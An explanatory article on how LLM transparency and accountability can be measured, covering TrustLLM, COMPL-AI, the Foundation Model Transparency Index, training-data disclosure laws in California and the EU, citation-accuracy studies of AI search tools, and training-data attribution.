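# Measuring transparency and accountability in LLMs, the two dimensions TrustLLM left without a benchmark

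## What TrustLLM defined, and why it built no test

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large collections of text and write text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Researchers compare them mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, run on several models. Early benchmarks tested skills such as answering questions. Later ones also tested qualities that affect whether people can rely on a model, such as whether it repeats stereotypes or leaks private data. Transparency and accountability regularly appear on lists of these qualities, but seldom with a score.

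Sun, Huang and colleagues first posted *TrustLLM* in January 2024 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML that year. They reviewed 600 papers and drew from them eight dimensions of a trustworthy model: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets, which cover only the first six dimensions. They defined transparency and accountability and discussed each in its own chapter. Their table comparing TrustLLM with 24 other benchmarks also has rows for only the first six.

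### How a tested dimension gets its score

TrustLLM, for example, tests machine ethics partly with MoralChoice, a dataset of short scenarios that each offer two possible actions. In the easy scenarios, one action is plainly better. In one, a colleague at a conference enjoys the workshops, and the model can either tell them to skip the workshops and network, or go along to a few with them. The prompt describes the scenario, labels the actions A and B, and asks for a letter and a brief explanation. Sun and colleagues shuffle the order of the options so that a model gains nothing by habitually picking the first one, then calculate the share of answers with the correct letter.

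The hard scenarios have no clearly better action. In one, a skiing accident has left the model's imagined partner in a vegetative state, with no written will. For these scenarios, the prompt no longer tells the model to reply with a letter, and a model scores well by declining to choose. A small classifier trained to recognise refusals scores the responses. GPT-4 got close to full marks on the easy scenarios but scored over 40% lower on the hard ones, while the Llama 2 models declined to choose 99.9% of the time.

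Treating refusal as the ethical answer is debatable, but an evaluator can apply that rule with just the question, the model's reply and a key. The other five dimensions are tested in much the same way with different metrics, such as accuracy at spotting false claims or the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests. The evaluator needs nothing from the developer except access to the model.

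### The two definitions and the discussion around them

TrustLLM defines transparency as how far the people who interact with an AI system can get information about it and its outputs. It defines accountability as "an obligation to inform and justify one's conduct to an authority", a wording that draws mostly on writing about accounting and public administration. Both definitions include a second party, either the people who get the information or the authority to whom the obligation is owed. By contrast, robustness is a system's ability to keep up its performance as circumstances change, which can be described without mentioning anyone else.

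In its chapter on transparency, TrustLLM acknowledges that the term has no universally accepted definition and describes three perspectives on it. The informational perspective concerns the disclosure of relevant details about a model or a system built on it. The normative perspective treats transparency as a virtue and supplies criteria for judging how public actors behave. The relational perspective treats transparency as a relationship between an agent and a recipient, so it cannot be an attribute of the agent alone. TrustLLM's own definition is mostly informational, but it is also slightly relational because it mentions the people interacting with the system.

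Sun and colleagues then sort the existing research into two approaches. In the first, developers document the model and its training data, which is practical and already common. In the second, researchers try to explain how the model arrives at its outputs, either by studying its internal workings or by having it write out intermediate steps before it answers. A user who wants to know both whose data the developer used and why the model gave a particular answer needs both approaches, because even a full account of one reveals little about the other.

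For accountability, the chapter relies on four barriers that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996, writing about ordinary software. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated these barriers for machine learning.

One barrier is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody is clearly accountable for it. TrustLLM gives the example of GPT-3, which was trained on 570 gigabytes of data, and then GPT-4, which incorporated users' feedback on GPT-3. Cooper and colleagues add that when a firm builds on someone else's pre-trained model, everyone who contributed to that model becomes part of the problem too. They still consider tracing a harm back through all these contributors a technical challenge that people can address, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to measure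 accountability. Bugs are another barrier, because developers can present them as nobody's fault. A language model that invents a fact or repeats a stereotype shows no error message, and its statistical nature makes the excuse more plausible than it was in 1996. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. It will misdiagnose some patients even when it performs as promised, so its developers can describe each misdiagnosis as expected.

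Another barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Users complain that "the AI" got something wrong and overlook the people who built or deployed it, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The last barrier, ownership without liability, arises when companies sell software but disclaim responsibility for its faults. ChatGPT's interface, for example, displayed a warning under the prompt box that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Sun and colleagues argue that such notices should not count as a general waiver of the company's obligations.

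### What accountability consists of

The barriers describe how accountability breaks down. Definitions of how it works usually come from political science. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and defend what it did. The forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. The actor's obligation can be formal, informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit.

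Two details matter for measurement. First, Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so a forum that never punishes anyone can still qualify. Second, the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman or audit chamber might just expose waste and leave it to parliament to apply pressure. The consequences range from fines to the embarrassment of explaining oneself in front of television cameras.

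Bovens also separates accountability from transparency, though people often use the two words as synonyms. Accountability requires open information, since a forum needs something to examine, but open information does not by itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum. If a developer posts a long safety report on its website, but no one in particular can demand answers about it and a bad report can have no consequences, the developer is transparent but not accountable.

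This definition is narrow partly to make accountability measurable. Broader uses of the word include fairness, efficiency, responsiveness and much else. Bovens objected that these cannot be measured on one scale, which makes it very hard to establish whether an official or organisation is subject to accountability at all. With the narrow definition, an observer can check whether a given arrangement meets each condition, which is a workable test, though only of institutions.

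TrustLLM is less consistent about who the actor is. Sun and colleagues introduce accountability as a virtue in a person or organisation, extend it to LLMs, and write that models "should autonomously provide explanations and justifications for their behavior". In the later chapter, the party that must account is mostly the company. Companies disclaim errors, might invoke the US law shielding online platforms from liability for other people's content, and would bear the costs of a stricter regime.

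The right test depends on whether the model or the company must account for itself. An evaluator could prompt a model for justifications and grade them, but those prompts are close to irrelevant if the company is the one accountable. Cooper and colleagues give a reason to prefer the company. They object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it treats accountability as a property of the technology, when it concerns what people owe one another, and because algorithms have no moral agency. Whether or not a model has moral agency, it can produce an explanation on request that may help a forum, but any fine or court order would fall on the company.

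### Why there is no test

Sun and colleagues briefly explain that they built tests for only six dimensions "due to the difficulty of benchmarking transparency and accountability". On transparency, they add that not all situations call for the same level of it, and that an evaluation should consider human factors, such as why people seek information. On accountability, they say only that achieving it overall is still far from practical, which concerns accountability itself more than how to test it.

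These reasons are sound but seem too weak to justify building no test. TrustLLM tests other dimensions that also vary with the situation. Its ethics test uses separate prompts for clear and unclear cases. Its privacy test compares models' answers about the use of personal information with those of human respondents, and reports the correlation (0.665 for ChatGPT, the best performer). One could imagine a similar test for how much information people need from a model in different settings.

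The definitions create harder obstacles. Developers hold most of the information that transparency concerns, such as what the training data contained or how large the model is. An evaluator can ask the model about these things but often has no way to check the answer. TrustLLM lists the size of four of its 16 models, including GPT-4, as "unknown", so nobody outside OpenAI could have graded an answer about GPT-4's size with confidence. Sun and colleagues also observe that some proprietary models, including Baidu's ERNIE, did well on the trustworthiness tests even though the technology responsible was undisclosed.

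An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by recording whether a developer has published a fact, without judging whether the fact is right. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this, but by reading documents rather than prompting models. Prompts are somewhat more useful for information about outputs, since an evaluator can ask a model for its sources or reasons. But the evaluator still has no answer key, because the stated reasons are also output, and checking them requires independent evidence of what produced the answer.

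Accountability is also hard to benchmark because of its timing. In Bovens's account, actors answer to a forum after the fact, but a benchmark usually produces its scores when there is no incident to explain and no forum in session. The accountability arrangement, meaning the laws, contracts and oversight bodies that would apply if something went wrong, does exist in advance. An evaluator can examine it before release, but not through a model's answers.

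### What to measure, and for whom

Before choosing a method, an evaluator has to decide whether to study a single output, a model or a company, because transparency and accountability involve quite different questions for each.

| Under study | Transparency question | Accountability question | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An output | What source or training text did this answer come from? | Who must answer for the harm it did? | The text, usage logs, training data |
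| A model | Can users tell when its answers are reliable? | Who approved its release, and on what grounds? | Tests of the model, internal records |
| A company | What does it disclose about its data and methods? | Which body can question it, and with what consequences? | Published documents, laws, contracts |

Transparency also depends on the audience. TrustLLM lists data scientists, developers, executives, regulators, auditors, end users and people affected by a model they never use. It adds that sharing information is not enough if the intended recipients cannot understand it. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug wants to know whether to trust the answer. A regulator may want evaluation results for the whole model, and an auditor may want the records behind them. Detailed technical documentation could help the auditor but be useless to the patient, and a score that records only whether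 information is available would miss that difference.

### A law turned into model tests

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to test transparency by running models. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, they translated the European Union's AI Act into technical requirements and attached benchmarks to them wherever they could. They evaluated 12 models, each in isolation from any product built around it. The framework covers the six principles that the Act defines. It omits accountability because the Act names it as a principle but neither discusses nor defines it. Transparency is one of the six, and Guldimann and colleagues found a measurable proxy for most of its parts.

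The Act obliges providers to inform those who deploy a system of its capabilities and limitations. COMPL-AI's proxy for this duty is the model's performance on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and coding. The results could go into the documentation that the Act requires, but they do not measure transparency, because they do not depend on what the provider tells deployers. A strong model from a secretive company would outscore a weak model whose developer had published every limitation.

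For interpretability, the ability of deployers to make sense of an output, the proxy is calibration: whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The metric is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

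Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, the gap for that group is 0.3. COMPL-AI computes the error twice, once from the model's assessment of its answers to trivia questions and once from the probabilities it assigns to the options in multiple-choice questions. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out some aspects of full interpretability, and the omission is large. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an error of zero, but the user can't tell from those scores which answers are wrong or why.

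The Act also requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. COMPL-AI asks the model 74 yes-or-no questions, some straightforward and some deliberately misleading, and reports how often it correctly denies being human. This is a reasonable check for models that claim to be human when asked, but it doesn't cover users who never ask. It also doesn't check for an on-screen label, which might satisfy the law on its own.

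COMPL-AI uses watermarking as its proxy for traceability. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer builds into generated text so that software can detect it later. COMPL-AI measures how often the detector catches watermarked text, how often it wrongly flags other text, and how well detection works after the text is paraphrased. It can do this only if the provider supplies a detection tool, so the score listed for a model depends on the company's cooperation.

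Explainability has no test. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tools for explaining an LLM's outputs and no rigorous way to measure how explainable they are. They judged that models' own explanations are often too unreliable to use. The Act also demands a general description of the model, covering matters such as its intended purpose and architecture. For this, the framework provides a form for the developer to fill in instead of a test, which is probably the right approach for facts that only the developer knows.

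COMPL-AI's main findings from the 12 models concern robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. Its transparency tests are useful for narrower purposes, such as helping a hospital choose the better-calibrated of two models. But a capable, well-calibrated model that identifies itself as a machine could get a high average across these proxies even if its developer had disclosed almost nothing.

A year after TrustLLM, a team with some of the same members introduced TrustGen in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The platform generates new test cases and varies their wording, so that evaluations do not go out of date or depend on one phrasing of a prompt. The paper's chapter on language models covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, and adds a new category, advanced AI risk. It again includes no test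 for transparency or accountability, although Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that the opacity of these models complicates establishing accountability. Generating new prompts keeps the tests current but does not supply the developer's records, or a forum with the power to ask for them.

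## Scoring what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what they have published, and gives one point for each yes. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses, so the index covers image generators such as Midjourney as well as LLMs. A team based at Stanford has published three editions since October 2023.

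### From indicators to a score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes five steps, starting with writing the indicators. Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. In 2025, 34 of them covered "upstream" resources such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 what happens "downstream", once people use it.

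To choose companies, the team contacted 23 developers in 2025 and asked each for a report on its flagship model. Seven agreed. One company said it was too busy, and another said this sort of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers were such firms. The team added six companies it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

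The third step is gathering information. Companies that took part had four to six weeks to write their reports. For the other six, the researchers searched websites, model documentation, papers and regulatory filings, and ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. It also returned material that only an expert could recognise as irrelevant.

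Two researchers then score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Finally, each company sees its draft scores and can respond. Companies clarified or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average. A company's score therefore depends a good deal on its willingness to argue its case.

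### How a company wins or loses a point

One upstream indicator gives developers a point for disclosing both the type and amount of the main hardware used in the final training run. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, earned the point by reporting that it used about 1,500 processors, a roughly 60/40 mix of Nvidia and Google chips, though this was less precise than its answer the year before.

Meta reported that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. It did not get the point for this indicator, which covers the size of the cluster, because it gave the type of chip but not the number. The same total could mean 10,000 chips running for a month or 30,000 for ten days. Meta's figure is still arguably more useful than AI21's for estimating the total computation.

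Other indicators became stricter in 2025. Earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but Wan and colleagues decided that an answer as broad as "text generation" was useless. Developers must now list the capabilities they specifically optimised for in post-training, the later stage of refining a model's behaviour. Seven of the 13 companies did so.

A developer can sometimes earn a point without giving the public the relevant information. If a developer rents its computers and does not know how much energy they used, it can earn the energy point by saying so and naming the company that does know. This is fair to small developers, but it leaves a gap for anyone adding up the industry's energy use.

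### Three editions, and what stays hidden

| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Top score | Who prepared the reports | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Index team | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | 7 by companies, 6 by the index team | Rewritten; 9 unchanged |

At the end of July 2026, the December 2025 edition was still the latest on the project's site, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Wan and colleagues also published that edition in a journal in 2026, so a 2026 citation does not refer to a fourth edition.

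IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and AI21 Labs scored 66. The other ten companies averaged about 30, with scores ranging from 46 for Anthropic to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

Companies disclose least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. They earned an average of 15% of the available points there, compared with 25% for data on how people use the model and 26% for computing power. Only IBM and Writer said what their models cost to build. No company disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the tests used to advertise the model, which matters because a model may do well on questions it was trained on. Companies scored much higher on rules for acceptable use (69%), and all of them published their terms of use.

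Some of the gaps are deliberate. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google argued that exact figures for training computation could help competitors work out its methods. Wan and colleagues also cite copyright lawsuits as a reason developers don't disclose information about their data. These pressures can't fully explain the results, since IBM earned every upstream point while Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

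### What a point is worth

Each indicator is worth one point, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators the team wrote about it. Data acquisition has 12, while the group labelled accountability has 3, covering a body that reviews the model before release, a policy protecting whistleblowers, and commitments to governments. A company could fail all three and still score 97, two points above IBM's record. Even full marks in this group would not show that a company is accountable in Bovens's sense, because the reviewing body can be internal and may have no power to impose consequences.

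Weighting also affects the actual rankings. In 2025 Google scored 41 points and Amazon 39. Wan and colleagues give percentages for 15 of the larger groups of indicators, and the two companies have 35 points each across those, so Google's lead comes entirely from the small groups left out. If the 15 groups counted equally, Amazon would be ahead, with an average of 42% to Google's 40%. Google has two more points than Amazon for data acquisition, each worth a twelfth of that group's score, while Amazon has one more point each for risks and mitigations, where a point is worth a fifth of the group's score.

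There is no neutral way to settle this. For someone who mainly wants to know about training data, the data indicators are more useful than either total, and Google does better on them. The total is more useful for spotting large differences, such as the one between IBM and xAI, which no reasonable weighting would reverse.

### Reading a change in the score

The mean score rose by 21 points in 2024 and fell by 17 in 2025. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the indicators but had companies submit their own reports. On average, companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators. Much of the rise therefore reflects real disclosure, though the index prompted it and some disclosures were simple, such as a company stating that it used no human labour to create training data.

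The 2025 fall is harder to interpret because both the indicators and the companies changed. The team wrote 55 new indicators and derived another 36 from old ones by changing, splitting or merging them. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49, only 5 or 6 points less than in 2024, and even that drop reflects both tougher questions and lost disclosures.

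Facts that a company has stopped publishing are better evidence of regression. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations), energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these and also stopped giving the size of its training data. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, nor a list of restricted behaviours like the one it had published for Llama 2. These companies disclosed less regardless of how the indicators changed, whereas a company that lost the capabilities point for writing "text generation" may have disclosed as much as before.

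Mistral's score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, partly because the team assessed a different model each year. The first was Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, and the second was the closed Mistral Medium 3. The company's flagship did become less open over that time.

### Company effort and open weights

Companies that wrote their own 2025 reports averaged 54 points, and those that left the reports to the index team averaged 25. One explanation is that a company can publish new facts that no outsider could have found, such as an organisation chart. Another is that secretive companies are less likely to take part. Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these, and the others averaged 3.5. The gap is narrower but remains,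 which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. If this continues, more of the scores will depend on what outsiders can find, and comparisons between companies will get worse.

Open weights are not a reliable sign that a developer discloses much. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a developer that releases them lets anyone download and run the model. The five developers of open-weight flagships outscored the other eight on average in 2025, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30. Writer scored 72 with closed weights. Researchers can study a downloaded model's behaviour closely, but the download does not show where the training data came from or who labelled it.

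### The critics' case

The first edition drew a long rebuttal within the month. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index really measured how well a company documents a commercial product. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, published the rebuttal on its blog.

The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from the BigScience research collaboration, to which they acknowledged ties. They found that the index team had marked some facts as undisclosed although they appeared in the project's paper. They also counted more than ten indicators that made no sense for a freely downloadable research model, such as the share of applications in each market sector, which its makers could not know without monitoring users. When the critics rescored BLOOM-Z, they gave it 85%. GPT-4 had scored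 48% on the index, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. The critics considered access to weights and training data the two most basic questions, but together these were worth 3 points out of 100.

The index team's replies are available mainly as quotations in the critique. The team said it would give points to a developer that stated it did not store or sell user data, and that releasing weights helped with six indicators. The critics answered that GPT-4 had earned five of those six without releasing its weights. The critics' argument on this point seems stronger, at least if the index is for researchers. A business choosing a supplier might reasonably care more about the other indicators.

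The 2025 edition addresses some of these complaints. It excludes academic and non-profit developers, counts an evaluation as reproducible only if the code and prompts are public, and reports how much scores changed after companies responded. Lambert was one of the outside reviewers of the new indicators. But open weights still earn a single point under their own indicator, and the team still settles disagreements between scorers by consensus instead of reporting the error bars critics wanted.

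The critics also predicted that companies would hire staff to write worthless documents for each indicator. IBM's 2025 report partly fits this prediction, since almost every answer copies the format of the index's examples. But its content is more useful than they expected. IBM was the only company to disclose its sources of licensed data, and it broke down the cost of its model.

### Whether the disclosures are true

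None of the five steps includes checking a disclosure against a company's internal records. For example, IBM put the cost of its Granite model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. The scorers could confirm that IBM had published a figure, but Wan and colleagues note that outsiders would find the cost very hard to estimate. Awarding the point therefore depends on trusting IBM's figure, and a specific but false answer could earn the same point.

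Two leaders of the index co-wrote *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which explains why disclosures about data are difficult to check. A model can learn from a book without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract the text does not prove that the developer left it out of the training data. Prompting a model cannot establish whether people consented to the use of their data or what the workers who labelled it were paid. Even an inspector with a copy of the disclosed data would struggle to show that it was complete, because testing for missing material requires some idea of what to look for.

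The index gives nobody the power to question a company, as a court can, so checking companies' claims falls to auditors and courts. In a copyright suit against Meta in 2026, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

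### Disclosure required by law

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the summary's 12 topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted material. Developers may give estimates for datasets that keep changing. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

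Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general over the law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that the law compels speech, takes its property and is too vague. California answers that the required summaries are ordinary factual information about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and the law remains in force. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18, and Popular AI found no decision as of November 28.

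Both xAI's argument and the state's depend on how much detail California can demand. A vague summary reveals few secrets, which weakens xAI's argument, but it also does little for the consumers the state says it is helping. The first summaries were vague. OpenAI's lists public internet material, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human trainers, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary also names broad groups. An illustrator would learn very little from either summary about whether a company trained on a particular drawing.

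The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a similar summary, using a template that the EU's AI Office released in July 2025. The requirement took effect for new models in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The template covers public and private datasets, web scraping, user data and synthetic data, as well as how the developer handled copyright limits and removed illegal content.

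Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries and had found only five by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement had not yet begun, so the count is better evidence of voluntary effort than of how well the law works. They also built a scoring scheme with 242 checks, grouped under transparency (for example, whether the information is complete and consistent) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). The scheme examines a summary in much more detail than the index examines any single document. Wan and colleagues expected the EU rule to improve future scores and aligned their data indicators with the template, but there is no newer edition to show whether scores improved.

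Shen and colleagues think such laws often require the wrong kind of disclosure for their stated goals. Users can learn from a general description that a dataset contains personal information, but to find out whether their own web page is in it, they need a way to submit the page and get a yes or no. The team, which has ties to the index, also faults it for leaving the purpose of each data indicator unclear.

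In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that even a complete list of a dataset's contents reveals little about why the developer chose that data, and that people need those reasons to contest the choice. For instance, AI companies run their own web crawlers but do not explain how those crawlers select pages. Research on crawlers suggests that this selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources from institutions. Dataset documentation tends to present a messy series of judgements as an orderly process, which makes it hard to see where someone could have chosen differently.

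Accountability requires a company to justify its conduct as well as describe it. California's AB 2013 requires some justification, since developers must explain why they cleaned or processed their data. These reasons are harder to verify than a dataset's contents, because a company could write a plausible explanation after the fact, and an outsider would need internal records from the time to test it.

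The European Parliament has called for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training, which would let a novelist find out whether a developer had used their book. But *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds that none of the transparency rules it examines requires any measure of how much a work influenced a model's outputs.

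## Tracing an output to where it came from

A summary of training data describes what a model was trained on overall, but a reader may want to know where a particular sentence came from. Researchers look for its origin in the web pages the answer cites, the training documents that influenced it, and the reasoning the model wrote before answering. They can also test the text for a watermark that identifies the system that generated it.

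### Cited sources

Many AI assistants now search the web and cite sources for the statements in their answers. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) scored such answers with two measures that later studies have adapted. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

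To calculate recall and precision, an evaluator splits the answer into statements, opens every cited page and judges whether it supports the statement. Suppose an answer contains eight statements and ten citations. If the citations fully support six of the statements, recall is 6/8, or 75%. If seven citations support their statement, precision is 7/10, or 70%. An evaluator needs both figures because an assistant could cite one page accurately for one statement, cite nothing for the other seven, and still have a precision of 100%, with a recall of only 12.5%.

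In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of check. In August 2025, they put 303 questions to nine public systems. Of these questions, 168 were on debated topics and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Some systems were ordinary AI search engines, and others were "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. For each answer, GPT-5 judged whether each source the system had listed supported each statement, making about 80,000 judgements in total.

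Their "citation accuracy" is the same as citation precision. They do not report recall, but they report the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, whether or not the answer cites that source for that statement.

| System | Citation precision | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
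| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

YouChat's results show why precision can mislead on its own. Nearly three quarters of its citations were accurate, but nearly three quarters of its relevant statements had no support. Deep research modes search more, yet YouChat and Perplexity left far more relevant statements unsupported in those modes than in their ordinary search modes, where the share was between 23% and 47%.

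These figures are more reliable for separating strong systems from weak ones than for ranking systems with similar scores. Venkit and colleagues had people repeat 100 of GPT-5's support judgements, and the correlation between the two sets was 0.62. If about half the pairs were supported, that would mean people and GPT-5 disagreed on roughly one pair in five. Gemini's precision is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. Perplexity's two scores are also hard to reconcile. Its average report had about six citations, three or four of them accurate, but there was only about one supported relevant statement for every six reports. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to sentences that the judge had classed as irrelevant.

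Other recent studies report quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark of 100 PhD-level tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, with 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. A survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), describes a study that classed about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. The studies use different questions, judges and standards of support, so comparing their scores is of little use.

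An evaluator can easily confirm that a link works and that the page is on topic, but these checks can miss factual errors. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), factual accuracy consistently fell when agents searched more deeply, while the scores for working links and relevant pages stayed stable. A user who clicks a few links to see that they lead somewhere sensible would probably not notice the decline.

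Models can also get the scholarly reference itself wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which older models frequently invented or misattributed references when asked about guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons. Measuring precision also requires checking that the cited paper supports the claim, since a real paper with the right authors and date may not.

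### Asking journalists to judge the whole answer

Some misuses of a source, such as presenting satire as news, are hard to catch by checking an answer one statement at a time. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC therefore had journalists judge the answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 media organisations in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to Search Engine Journal, they used the free versions of the assistants and collected answers to 30 shared questions and optional local ones between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The German broadcaster DW reports that journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

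The EBU found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and sourcing was the biggest cause. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 31% of the answers had sourcing issues. The overall figure depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants.

In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had significant issues, down from 51% in a similar test the BBC ran several months earlier. The study's overall figure of 45% covers more than the BBC's part, so it should not be compared with the earlier 51%. Many publishers that normally block AI assistants lifted their blocks while the team collected answers, so an ordinary user of the same assistants might have got worse sourcing.

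### Why a supporting source may not be the origin

Even perfect recall and precision would not establish where an answer came from. Venkit and colleagues note that LLMs also hold knowledge in their weights from training. An assistant asked for the boiling point of ethanol might produce the number from memory and attach a chemistry page that its search returned. The page supports the statement, but the assistant would have written the same thing without it.

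An assistant can also use pages that it never cites. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points to research that separates the pages an assistant appears to have visited from those it cites, and warns against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of what it retrieved. The origin of a cited page may also be hard to trace. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes an audit in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. A citation to one of these pages might lead to another model's output, although detectors make mistakes.

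An evaluator who controls what the assistant retrieves can test a citation by removing the page and asking the question again. If the statement doesn't change, the assistant didn't need the page. Outsiders usually can't run this test on a commercial product. A source that supports the statement is enough for a patient checking a dose, but not for a newspaper that wants payment because an assistant used its article, or for an investigator trying to learn how an error got into an answer.

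### Training data

When a model answers from memory, the answer comes from somewhere in its training data. Researchers try to find the source with influence estimates, which estimate how much the output would have changed if a particular document had been missing from training. Measuring this directly requires retraining the model without the document. Doing that for each of billions of documents is impossible, so researchers approximate the result.

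During training, each document shifts the model's weights slightly in some direction. The usual approximation compares that direction with the one that would make the output in question more likely. The document gets a positive influence score if the two directions roughly agree and a negative score if they oppose each other. More elaborate versions adjust for how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another.

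To find out whether the estimates are any good, researchers use the linear datamodeling score. They draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing perhaps half the documents, and train a separate model on each subset. They record how likely each retrained model is to produce the output. Then they predict the same quantity without looking at those models, by adding up the influence scores of the documents in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results:

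LDS = rank correlation, over subsets S, of Σ (influence of each document in S) with the output of the model trained on S

A score of 1 means the estimates put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means they are no better than chance. For example, with five retrained models (a real test needs many more), estimates that swapped only the top two would score 0.9.

This test is the closest thing to ground truth in training-data attribution because it compares the estimates with what happens when documents are missing. It is expensive, so researchers mostly run it on models far smaller than commercial ones, and a method that works on a small model may not work as well on a large one. The results are also noisy because two models trained on identical data can differ by chance.

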